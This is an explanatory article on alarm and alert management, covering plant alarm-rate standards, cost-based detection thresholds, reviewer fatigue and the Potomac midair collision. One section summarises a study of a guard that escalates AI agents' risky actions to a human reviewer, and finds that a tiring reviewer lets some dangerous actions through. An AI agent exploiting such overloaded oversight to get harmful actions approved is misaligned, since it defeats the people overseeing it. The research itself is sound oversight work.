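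The agreement between the three documents is not independent confirmation, because EEMUA describes the two standards as aligned with its guide. It describes the guide as the work of alarm system users with input from HSE, which had earlier commissioned a survey of alarm practice. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes that survey. According to Reising and Montgomery, the survey found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes and led to the EEMUA guide. EEMUA therefore knew the average rate in plants when it set its target at about a fifth of it, but a survey of practice cannot establish how many alarms a person can handle.

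Later work partly filled that gap. Reising and two colleagues filmed operators dealing with upsets in a training simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. At that level, an operator could handle about one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes. This matches the EEMUA limit for upsets, but the calculation was made five years after the limit was set.

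Researchers at Louisiana State University then tested the rates directly, for a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors. In the first experiment, students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per ten minutes. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20. Response times did not differ among the four lower rates, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an account by two people involved in the research.

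In the second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators, who each faced rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. They could not have kept up with the highest rate for long, because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes. The operators protected the urgent alarms by giving less time to the low-priority ones. In a repeat of the students' test, the professionals did no better than the students at 10 alarms per ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20.

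On this evidence the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes looks cautious, as Chemical Processing concludes, at least for trained people with nothing else to do. The article stresses that last condition because a real operator also has to monitor the plant, adjust it and talk to colleagues. The long-run target of one alarm per ten minutes has much less evidence to support it. None of these experiments lasted a full shift, and the students coped with ten times that rate for a short time. The IChemE Safety Centre instead justifies the target by the time an operator needs, about ten minutes, to assess an alarm, correct the problem and watch the process recover. Dunn and Sands admit that "not everyone agrees with these numbers", and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering has called for more human-factors research to validate them.

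Plants can meet the target for average alarm rate but rarely the one for peak rate. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged one to two. In the worst periods, only two consoles came close to the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, while 24 exceeded 100 at least once. EEMUA rates more than 100 as excessive and very likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system. Actual alarm rates were probably higher than the survey found, because companies had better records for their better consoles. The two consoles that came close to the limit may also have had no serious upset during the survey.

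For fleets, the method behind the peak figure is more useful than the figure. A team can time how long its own operators need per alert, then divide 80% of the available time by that number. If a remote operator needs two and a half minutes to look at a vehicle's surroundings, decide and give an instruction, the limit is about three alerts in ten minutes, not ten. The measure based on the ten most frequent alarms works poorly for fleets because a plant may have thousands of different alarms, while a fleet may have only 20 types of alert. With 20 types, the top ten always account for at least half of the load.

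### Milford Haven and the problem of floods

An alarm system is most valuable during an upset, when a single fault can set off dozens of alarms. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion and fires on 24 July 1994. HSE's investigators found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators might have noticed the contradiction from an overview of the process, but their displays didn't provide one.

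HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings, and concludes that it made the operators' response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and had not maintained its instruments properly.

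Removing alarms could have given the operators more time to doubt the false reading from the valve, but it would not have corrected the reading. They would still have needed a display that let them compare the flow into each part of the plant with the flow out. A 1998 HSE research report, summarised in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, found that the alarm problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable.

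### An experiment with and without filtering

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether filtering alarms helps, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87. The first group got every alarm. The second had non-critical alarms filtered out and used procedures on paper. The third had the same filtering, with procedures on the screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI aid that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

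Each volunteer dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the volunteer had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the volunteer also had to regulate a pump. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The volunteer had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was assumed to need to fix the cause.

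Filtering made little difference during the first two faults. In the first, the filtered group had fewer alarms and acknowledged more of them, but made no fewer errors. In the second, the groups did not differ on any measure. In the flood, the filtered group failed significantly less often (p = 0.034). It also acknowledged and silenced more alarms and kept the reactor stable for longer, although its temperature settings were further from the values in the procedure.

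People using on-screen procedures responded faster to the first fault than people using paper. On the second fault their results were more consistent, while people using paper were more often either excellent or poor. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people using on-screen procedures acknowledged fewer alarms. The AI aid helped a great deal with the two simpler faults. Its users reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms, and on the second fault their outcomes were also less serious. During the flood, they acknowledged more alarms than the third group but did not do measurably better at anything else.

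Amazu and colleagues then used two statistical models to estimate each group's probability of success. The first figure in each cell below comes from a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on each other, and the figure in brackets comes from a logistic regression.

| Fault | No filtering | Filtering | Filtering, on-screen procedures | Filtering, on-screen procedures, AI aid |
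|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.99 (0.96) | 0.99 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.97) |
| Nitrogen supply | 0.69 (0.79) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.91 (0.89) |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | 0.22 (0.31) | 0.52 (0.38) | 0.36 (0.43) | 0.31 (0.45) |

The two models give different results for the flood. Filtering with paper procedures worked best in the network's estimates, and each further tool made things worse, whereas each tool helped a little in the regression's estimates. The regression deserves less weight here because it used a single coefficient for the group number, which pushes its estimates to rise or fall steadily from the first group to the fourth. The network's ranking is also uncertain, because only the step from no filtering to filtering made a significant difference in direct comparisons of error rates. The study's conclusion that paper procedures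 may work better than more advanced tools in a crisis is therefore a hypothesis to test.

The plant activated about the same number of alarms during the flood in both groups (p = 0.58), since filtering changes only what reaches the operator. The treatment is also described as alarm prioritisation, so the improvement may have come as much from seeing which alarms mattered as from seeing fewer.

### Which logged behaviours predicted success

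The researchers also tested whether a plant could predict failures from its ordinary logs, without fitting operators with eye trackers. The network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and the regression 86%, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. The network caught 78% of the failures and the regression 71%.

In both models, the number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors of failure, and people failed more often when there were more alarms. People who opened more of the plant's process displays failed less often. The number of alarms acknowledged improved the network's predictions but dropped out of the regression. The time people took to first switch a control between automatic and manual did not predict failure.

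Silencing is not among the key predictors in either model. This does not show that silencing was harmless, because it was not an input to the regression. The group that silenced more alarms in the flood also failed less often, so a supervisor who treated silencing as a sign of carelessness would have misjudged these volunteers.

Two of the successful predictors, alarm count and response time, are partly circular. A volunteer who mishandles a fault sets off further alarms, so a high count can be a result of failure as well as a cause. In the flood, "response time" meant how long the person kept working before the temperature rose sharply, which is close to a measure of success. When the researchers added questionnaire scores for workload and situational awareness, the number of alarms dropped out of the regression.

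### Fewer alerts and greater safety

An audit that halves the number of alerts shows that the team can remove alerts, but the lower count does not show whether operators now miss fewer dangers. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* (Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues, 2021) reviews the measures that plants use and discusses the industry's focus on numbers rather than on assessing quality.

A hospital can report the same drop in alarms whether or not it keeps the ones that need action. In the larger of the two studies of children's nurses, 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. Suppose the hospital had cut the total by 90%, to about 1,175. It might have kept all 50 alarms that needed action or lost 25 of them, and the reported reduction would be 90% in both cases. Nurses might not have responded faster either, since recent needless alarms had not slowed them.

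Accidents and harm to patients are usually too rare for counting them to show whether an audit of alerts has affected safety. Suppose a fleet has averaged one injury per 200 shifts, and has none in the 100 shifts after an audit. The chance of that result is 61% if the audit did not change the risk, and still 37% if it doubled the risk. A team that relied on injury counts could take a long time to detect a harmful change, and would detect it only after someone had been hurt.

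Events that needed a human are far more common than injuries. The invented fleet has six such events per shift, or 600 in 100 shifts, and for each one the team can check whether an alert reached the operator and how long somebody took to act. If alerts fall from 126 a shift to 40 and operators still deal with the same share of these events at least as quickly, the audit has removed interruptions without causing operators to miss more dangers. If they deal with a smaller share, the team should restore the alerts that would have flagged the events they missed.

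## Setting the threshold between missed dangers and needless alerts

Most detectors score each event, for example by estimating the chance that an object ahead of a vehicle is a person, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but produces more false alerts. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that a detector's ability to tell dangerous events from harmless ones usually depends on the technology, while anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold. A team that cannot get a better detector can therefore still adjust the balance between missed dangers and false alerts.

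### The standard rule

Suppose the detector estimates that an event is dangerous with probability p. Silence has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alert. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The system should therefore raise an alert when

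p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alert

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold for raising an alert is a 1% probability of danger. By this rule, alerts that just reach the threshold are still worth raising, even though 99 in 100 of them will be false.

Weather forecasters use a slightly different form of the rule, which Roulston and Smith (2004) explain with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. The villagers lose $60 worth of work each time they run to help the shepherd boy, and $600 worth of sheep if a wolf comes and they stay at home. The boy should therefore call them when the chance of a wolf exceeds 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. This agrees with the rule above if a miss counts as $540, which is the $600 loss minus the $60 worth of work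 the villagers would have lost by preventing it.

The rule works only if p is a real probability, and many detectors produce scores that only look like probabilities. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, tested a system that uses microphones on a car to detect vehicles hidden behind a corner. Its raw scores, read as probabilities, were wrong by about 17 percentage points on average. They then adjusted the scores to match how often a vehicle had actually been coming, which cut the error to about 3 points.

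A probability must also reflect how rare dangers are. Botzer and colleagues give a version of the rule that shows this separately. The system should raise an alert when a reading is more likely to come from a dangerous event than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

(harmless events ÷ dangerous events) × (cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a miss)

In the invented delivery fleet, 999 events are harmless for each one that needs a human. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the factor is 999 ÷ 99, or about 10.

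The fleet's detector has so far used a sensitive setting. Suppose a stricter one is available:

| Per eight-hour shift, with 6 real dangers | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangers caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless events flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| True alerts | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| False alerts | 120 | 12 |
| Alert precision | 4.5% | 29% |

The sensitive setting catches 0.9 more dangers per shift and adds 108 false alerts, or 120 for each extra danger caught. By the standard rule, it is the better choice if a miss does more than 120 times as much harm as a false alert. If an operator needs a minute to dismiss a false alert, 120 of them take two hours, which is a small amount of time to spend preventing an injury.

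### What the rule assumes about the operator

The rule counts a danger as dealt with once the alert sounds. Using it therefore means assuming that operators respond as well to 126 alerts a shift as to 17. In laboratory experiments, however, people respond less to alerts that are usually false.

Suppose operators act correctly on 60% of true alerts under the sensitive setting and on 90% under the strict one. They would handle about 3.4 of the six dangers under the sensitive setting (5.7 × 0.6) and about 4.3 under the strict one (4.8 × 0.9). The strict setting also produces fewer false alerts, so under these assumptions it is better no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alert.

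Operators handle more dangers under the sensitive setting only if they act on more than about 76% of its true alerts (4.32 ÷ 5.7). At 80%, they would handle 0.24 more dangers per shift than under the strict setting, but with 450 false alerts for each extra danger instead of 120.

The break-even point between any two settings depends on the ratio of their hit rates. Here that ratio is 80 ÷ 95, or 84%, so operators will respond to fewer dangers with the sensitive setting if its extra alerts reduce their response rate by more than about a sixth. A team can measure hit rates from its logs but can learn response rates only by watching its own operators.

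Roulston and Smith built the same idea into the forecasters' rule. In their model, the share of people who act on a warning equals the warning threshold raised to a power λ, so people respond more when warnings are rarer and more often right. If λ is zero, everyone acts on every warning and the standard rule holds. If λ is 0.2, about 40% of people act on warnings when the threshold is 1%, and about 79% when it is 30%. With the same λ, if acting costs 1% of the possible loss and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold rises from 1% to about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half.

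The saving shrinks to below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom issue. A fleet is similar at least in that its dangers are rare, so a better detector may help it more than a higher threshold. Roulston and Smith also admit that the real relationship between threshold and response is poorly understood.

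Unlike the invented detector, a real one may miss many more dangers when its threshold rises. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes alerts for declines in the performance of AI agents. In a test on past data, a stricter threshold raised precision from 58% to 68% but cut the share of real declines caught from 47.5% to 21%. For every 100 real declines, the stricter threshold would avoid about 24 false alerts and miss about 26 more declines. It would help operators handle more declines only if, under the more sensitive threshold, they responded to less than half as large a share of alerts.

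Wickens and Colcombe's experiment also supports a lower threshold. One group of 12 student pilots had a traffic alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. Another group of 12 had an alert with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots in the second group did better on their other task and were much better at telling aircraft that would come too close from those that would pass safely (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), although they responded about a second more slowly in some conditions.

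Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement in detection. The lower threshold still gave a precision of 70%, and they advise caution in applying the result to systems with a precision below 50%. The invented fleet's sensitive setting has a precision of 4.5%, far below the range they tested.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to software agents. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, such as deleting files, from 0 to 100. It then allows the action or escalates it to a human reviewer. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, mostly chosen to be difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked.

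Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to escalating a safe action, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. The standard rule leads to much the same policy, because a penalty ratio of 50 to 1 means escalating any action with more than about a 2% chance of being one that should be blocked.

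Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The reviewer's reliability r, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of actions already reviewed, ℓ, and on a capacity, C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65, where it stays. If the guard escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them. The simulation gave these results for three capacities:

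| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of them. Even the best policy let through between a fifth and more than half of the dangerous actions, partly because the guard was poor at recognising them.

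Turan assumed the reviewer's decline without measuring it, chose the capacities, the slope and the 20% floor, and says the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The formula also has no recovery, so taking a break does not help the reviewer.

Another weakness is that Turan alone assigned the labels. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers. The three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, and their majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions. Also, two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. An escalation rate of 64% would be far too high for an agent that proposes one dangerous action in a thousand.

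The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated people. Zhang and colleagues compared their assumed fatigue curves with a published study of radiologists reading breast X-rays, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is much gentler than the one in Turan's simulation, where reliability falls from 100% to 20% in 40 reviews.

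The largest study of real work found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read breast X-rays from 1.07 million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

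By contrast, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists became worse at recognising healthy cases during the morning, correctly clearing 82.7% early on and 71.7% later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that people behave differently in experiments, where no patient's health is at stake. The experts in their own study could also choose their pace and breaks, which an operator facing a stream of alerts often cannot do. The English results are therefore a reason to doubt Turan's steep curve, but they do not show how well someone would perform when approving an agent's commands between other tasks.

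Mou and colleagues' software tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct and sends more or fewer cases accordingly, without assuming any particular curve. It did better than methods that ignore time, although again with simulated reviewers. This approach would be hard to use in a fleet for rare dangers, because weeks might pass before anyone learned whether an operator had judged one correctly.

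### From error rates to alerts per hour

A false alert rate means little until the team knows how often the detector makes a decision:

false alerts per hour = harmless decisions per hour × false alert rate

The invented fleet meets about 750 events an hour, so a 2% rate produces 15 false alerts. If the software instead judged all 30 vehicles once a second, it would make 108,000 decisions an hour, and the same 2% rate would produce up to 2,160 false alerts. Reducing that to 15 would require a rate of about 0.014% per decision.

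Xu and Sankar used real recordings to test how the threshold affects false alarms in their system for hearing hidden cars. They set the threshold by limiting the share of short time windows in which the system could wrongly report a vehicle. A 1% limit gave 58 false alarms an hour, a 2% limit gave 107 and a 5% limit gave 262. Even the 1% limit would interrupt a driver about once a minute.

The software processes sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so if 1% of readings were false, there would be about 360 false readings an hour. There are fewer alarms than this, presumably because neighbouring readings often belong to the same alarm.

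These hourly figures are very uncertain because the recordings contained only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of sound without a hazard. A single false alarm therefore counts as 9.7 an hour. The figure of 107 an hour comes from 11 alarms and has a 95% interval of 19 to 214.

At the 2% setting, the system detected 88% of 42 hidden approaches, on average 1.7 seconds before the vehicle came into view. At 5% it detected 93%, or about two more vehicles, but raised 155 more false alarms an hour. The car carrying the microphones was stationary in all these tests. When it moved, the system detected only 29% of approaches at the 2% setting.

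A team can also set the threshold according to the number of alerts its operators can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) does this for software that looks for unusual activity on a computer network. The detectors produced an average of about 4,650 scores a minute over 337 minutes. To average at most one alert a minute, the system could flag only the most unusual 0.02% of scores. In the test it produced 0.64 alerts a minute. A version that adjusted the threshold to the flow of data produced 0.43 a minute, spread more evenly.

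A limit of this kind controls the load but not the number of missed dangers. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that an intensive care unit also set a minimum precision, which is the share of alerts that need action. Software that scores 20 patients six times a day and flags 5% of the scores would raise six alerts a day. If the staff will accept at most two, the software can flag no more than 1.7% of scores. They might also want at least one in three alerts to need action. The paper proposes agreeing such limits with the staff before training the model. A fleet team should also set a minimum share of dangers to catch, and look for a better detector or more operators if no threshold satisfies all its limits.

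People are poor at choosing thresholds without such figures. Botzer and colleagues asked engineering students to set the threshold of a fault detector in a simulated factory. Every student knew how common faults were and what each kind of error cost. Some also saw the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, while others saw how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it stayed silent. On average, every group missed the best threshold, but the students who saw how often alerts and silences were right came closest.

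The hospital programme in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* similarly shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the precision and the share of cases caught at several possible thresholds before they choose one. A fleet team could make a table of the same measures from its logs, with alerts per operator per hour as the first column.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

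The case for a low threshold is strongest when a miss could kill someone. Because a death is irreversible and a needless alert takes only a minute or so of attention, the standard rule can justify an alert when the probability of danger is well below 1%. Under the strict setting, the invented fleet's detector misses about 1.2 real dangers every shift, and training operators to respond better to alerts cannot help with these. A weak response to alerts may be easier to fix, for instance with more staff or with video that makes each alert quicker to check. If operators acted on 90% of true alerts under the sensitive setting, they would handle 5.1 of the six dangers.

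This argument depends on the team achieving that response rate. If the response rate stays at 60%, the low threshold leads to more missed dangers than the strict one, and the severity of a miss becomes a reason to avoid the low threshold.

For some dangers, a system can avoid the trade-off between missed dangers and needless alerts by automatically taking a mild precaution on weak evidence and saving its alerts for strong evidence. For emergencies involving advanced AI models, *Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposes a similar scale, with a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering a model's output and a high one for shutting the model down.

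In the invented fleet, vehicles could slow down automatically whenever a score fell between the strict and sensitive thresholds. That would happen about 109 times a shift, or three to four times per vehicle, and would catch an average of 0.9 real dangers per shift. Operators would still get only 17 alerts. If slowing down resolved half of these dangers, the fleet would handle about 4.8 of the six, compared with 4.3 under the strict setting alone. Slowing down works as well the hundredth time as the first, so the standard rule needs no correction for operator fatigue here.

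The rule needs a realistic estimate of the harm a needless precaution can do. A vehicle that brakes for a shadow may be hit from behind. Uber had suppressed emergency braking, partly because of false alarms, in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Slowing gently for no reason does less harm than a needless emergency stop, so it justifies a lower threshold. Some dangers have no safe automatic response. A vehicle stalled on a level crossing, for example, cannot make itself safer by stopping, so the system should alert a remote operator even if the evidence is weak.

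## Showing how urgent an alert is

After a system raises an alert, the operator must judge how serious the danger is and how fast to act. If all alerts look and sound alike, the operator has to work this out from other information, sometimes within seconds. An air traffic controller in Washington had to do this on 29 January 2025, shortly before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard.

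### The collision over the Potomac River

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its inquiry a year later. According to its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet was circling at night towards a runway whose approach path crossed a helicopter route along the river. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot answered that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning that the pilots would watch the jet and keep clear of it themselves. Five airplanes were approaching from that direction, each visible only as a point of light, and NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

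| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The tower's conflict alert begins |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. At about the same time, the jet's crew hear an automatic "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks the words |
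| 15 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter and pull up |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert began, according to Soper's presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). At that point, FAA rules called for a safety alert, a radio call that gives a crew the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to make immediately. The controller did not issue one to either crew. The NTSB concluded that such a call could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

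The tower's conflict alert consists of a sound, a flashing "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display, and a list of the aircraft involved. Three calculations can trigger it. Some predict where the aircraft are going, while others use their current positions. The signal is the same whichever calculation triggers it and however severe the conflict is, so the controller has to work out the severity from the radar display.

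These alerts were common at the tower. In the half hour before the accident, one was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and the radar recordings for the last 18 minutes show five activations. Controllers reported that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the conflict. NTSB also cites a 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities, which gives an estimate of 81–87% nuisance alerts. Wilson (2026), in another presentation to the Board, called desensitisation "a concern". In recommendation A-26-20, NTSB (2026) asked the FAA for "more salient and meaningful alerts" based on the severity of the conflict, and in A-26-21 for training in their use.

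There is little evidence that frequent alerts had made this controller less responsive to them, and research on whether they have this effect on controllers in general is mixed. He questioned the helicopter crew roughly six seconds after the alert began, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. In a study that the NTSB cites, expert tower controllers' average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event.

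The controller's choice of words mattered more than the delay. The NTSB explains that asking a question took less thought than issuing a safety alert, which requires an overloaded controller to work out a position, a distance and a manoeuvre. This is conjecture, but a more urgent sound might have convinced him that this conflict was worse than the others, and an alert that also displayed the position and a suggested manoeuvre for him to read out might have helped more.

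Even a better alert would have been only a last defence. The NTSB found that the main causes were the placement of the helicopter route so close to the approach path, the FAA's failure to review it, and the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation. A helicopter flying over the shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The accident helicopter was higher than that, and its crew did not keep clear of the jet. The NTSB also cited the workload in the tower, where one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. It listed the limits of the cockpit alerting systems as a contributing factor, but did not list the tower's uniform alert as a cause or a contributing factor.

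### The missing instruction in the cockpit

The jet carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which alerts the crew in two steps. It first issues a traffic advisory, the spoken words "Traffic, traffic" with a yellow symbol on a display, to prompt the crew to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The airline trained its crews to follow this instruction even if it contradicted the controller.

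The jet's crew got the first step about 20 seconds before the collision but never got the second, because TCAS withholds its instructions when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The jet was at about 450 feet. The designers set this limit so that aircraft waiting on the ground to depart would not trigger nuisance alerts in landing aircraft. Modern transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft to radar, can also transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground. This makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody lowered the limit.

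The crew had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so they could only search for a dark helicopter against city lights while flying a demanding approach. They would have heard the same two words for a much milder conflict. An urgency scale is misleading wherever designers have switched off its top level, because the worst dangers then look no worse than moderate ones.

The NTSB simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no instruction, because it has the same height limit. When the simulation allowed instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible. Feasibility also depends on how many needless instructions lower limits would cause on ordinary approaches, which a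 simulation of one accident cannot show.

### One alarm or several levels

A graded alert has two or more levels of urgency. In a likelihood alert, the level depends on how probable the danger is. Levels can also depend on how bad the outcome would be or how soon it would come, and these three measures can rank the same alerts differently. One vehicle may be certain to run out of charge in an hour, while another has a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist in ten seconds. If a designer labels alerts only "high" and "low", operators have to guess whether the label refers to likelihood, severity or time.

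One possible improvement to the tower's alert has the same problem. An FAA manager testified that available software could use different colours or sounds depending on which of the three calculations had triggered the alert. This would help if one calculation tends to pick out the worst conflicts, but the NTSB asked for alerts based on how severe a conflict is, not how the system detected it.

The invented delivery fleet shows what a likelihood alert could gain. Such an alert can use both the sensitive and the strict setting of the detector, with a red alert for scores above the strict threshold and an amber one for scores between the two:

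| Alert | Alerts per shift | Real dangers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm at the sensitive setting | 126 | 5.7 | 4.5% |
| Red | 17 | 4.8 | 29% |
| Amber | 109 | 0.9 | 0.8% |

When operators responded to the single alarm 60% of the time, they dealt with 3.4 of the shift's six dangers. If colour leads them to respond to 90% of true red alerts and 30% of amber ones, they deal with 4.6. If they ignored every amber alert, they would still do better than with the single alarm if they acted on more than about 71% of the true red ones.

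These response rates are assumptions. In the example, almost one real danger per shift arrives as an amber alert. Only about one amber alert in 120 is real, so operators will soon learn to disregard them, including the real ones. That favours showing operators only the red alerts and having the system slow down automatically for amber ones.

The few experiments give mixed support. In their study of pilots, Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from using three levels of traffic alert instead of two. However, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite research in which two-stage warnings made drivers more aware of the situation and less stressed than single-stage ones. The first stage also gives drivers more notice, so the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the levels.

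Alert levels can do harm if they are wrong. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports an experiment on sorting computer security alerts in which a display with misaligned confidence signals led to worse decisions than the baseline display. The study attributes this mainly to overconfidence and misused thresholds. A likelihood alert therefore needs scores that match how often the danger is real, and a top level that stays rare, because a display that shows red all day works like an alarm with only one level.

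*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system with a graded alert. Software estimates what share of a herd have their heads up, a sign that the drone is disturbing them, and the operator sets a threshold to suit the animals. An indicator turns yellow silently as the share approaches the threshold, then turns red with a single chime when the share exceeds it. If the share stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt flashes, so an operator who missed the chime gets a stronger signal.

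Kline and colleagues replayed recordings of seven missions through the software. In the four in which the animals fled, it detected their unease an average of 51 seconds before they did so. With a simulated operator who always reacted within five seconds, the projected share of usable video rose from 72% to 83%. The replays show that there was time for a graded warning, but no real operator used the alerts, so it is still untested whether people would respond to each step as intended.

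### What to put in an alert

An operator who has noticed an alert needs to know what is wrong, where, how much time is left and what to do. The alerts in the Potomac case, and three that the pilots did not get, differ widely in how much of this they contain:

| Alert | What is wrong | Where | Time left | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower conflict alert | Two named aircraft in conflict | On the radar display | No | No |
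| Cockpit traffic advisory | "Traffic, traffic" | At most on a display | No | No |
| Cockpit resolution advisory (withheld) | Traffic | On a display | Act promptly | "Climb" or "Descend" |
| Spoken alert with position (simulated) | Traffic | "12 o'clock, low, two miles" | Only through the distance | No |
| Controller's safety alert (not given) | Traffic | Clock position and distance | "Immediately" | Turn, climb or descend |

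The most obvious omission from the alert was the other aircraft's location. A pilot who hears "Traffic, traffic" must look down at a display to find the direction and then look outside again. The NTSB simulated an existing type of alert that speaks the position. It would have sounded 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, whereas the real advisory sounded about 20 seconds before. The NTSB recommends adding clock position, relative height, distance and vertical movement to the spoken advisories of collision-avoidance systems.

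The controller's question to the helicopter crew named the type of jet but not its position, and the crew were probably watching another airplane. The NTSB observes that a phrase such as "ten o'clock" would have shown the instructor where to look. An alert can do the same for a remote operator by opening the right vehicle's camera view with the hazard marked. With a message such as "obstacle detected, vehicle 17", the operator still has to find the camera view and then the obstacle.

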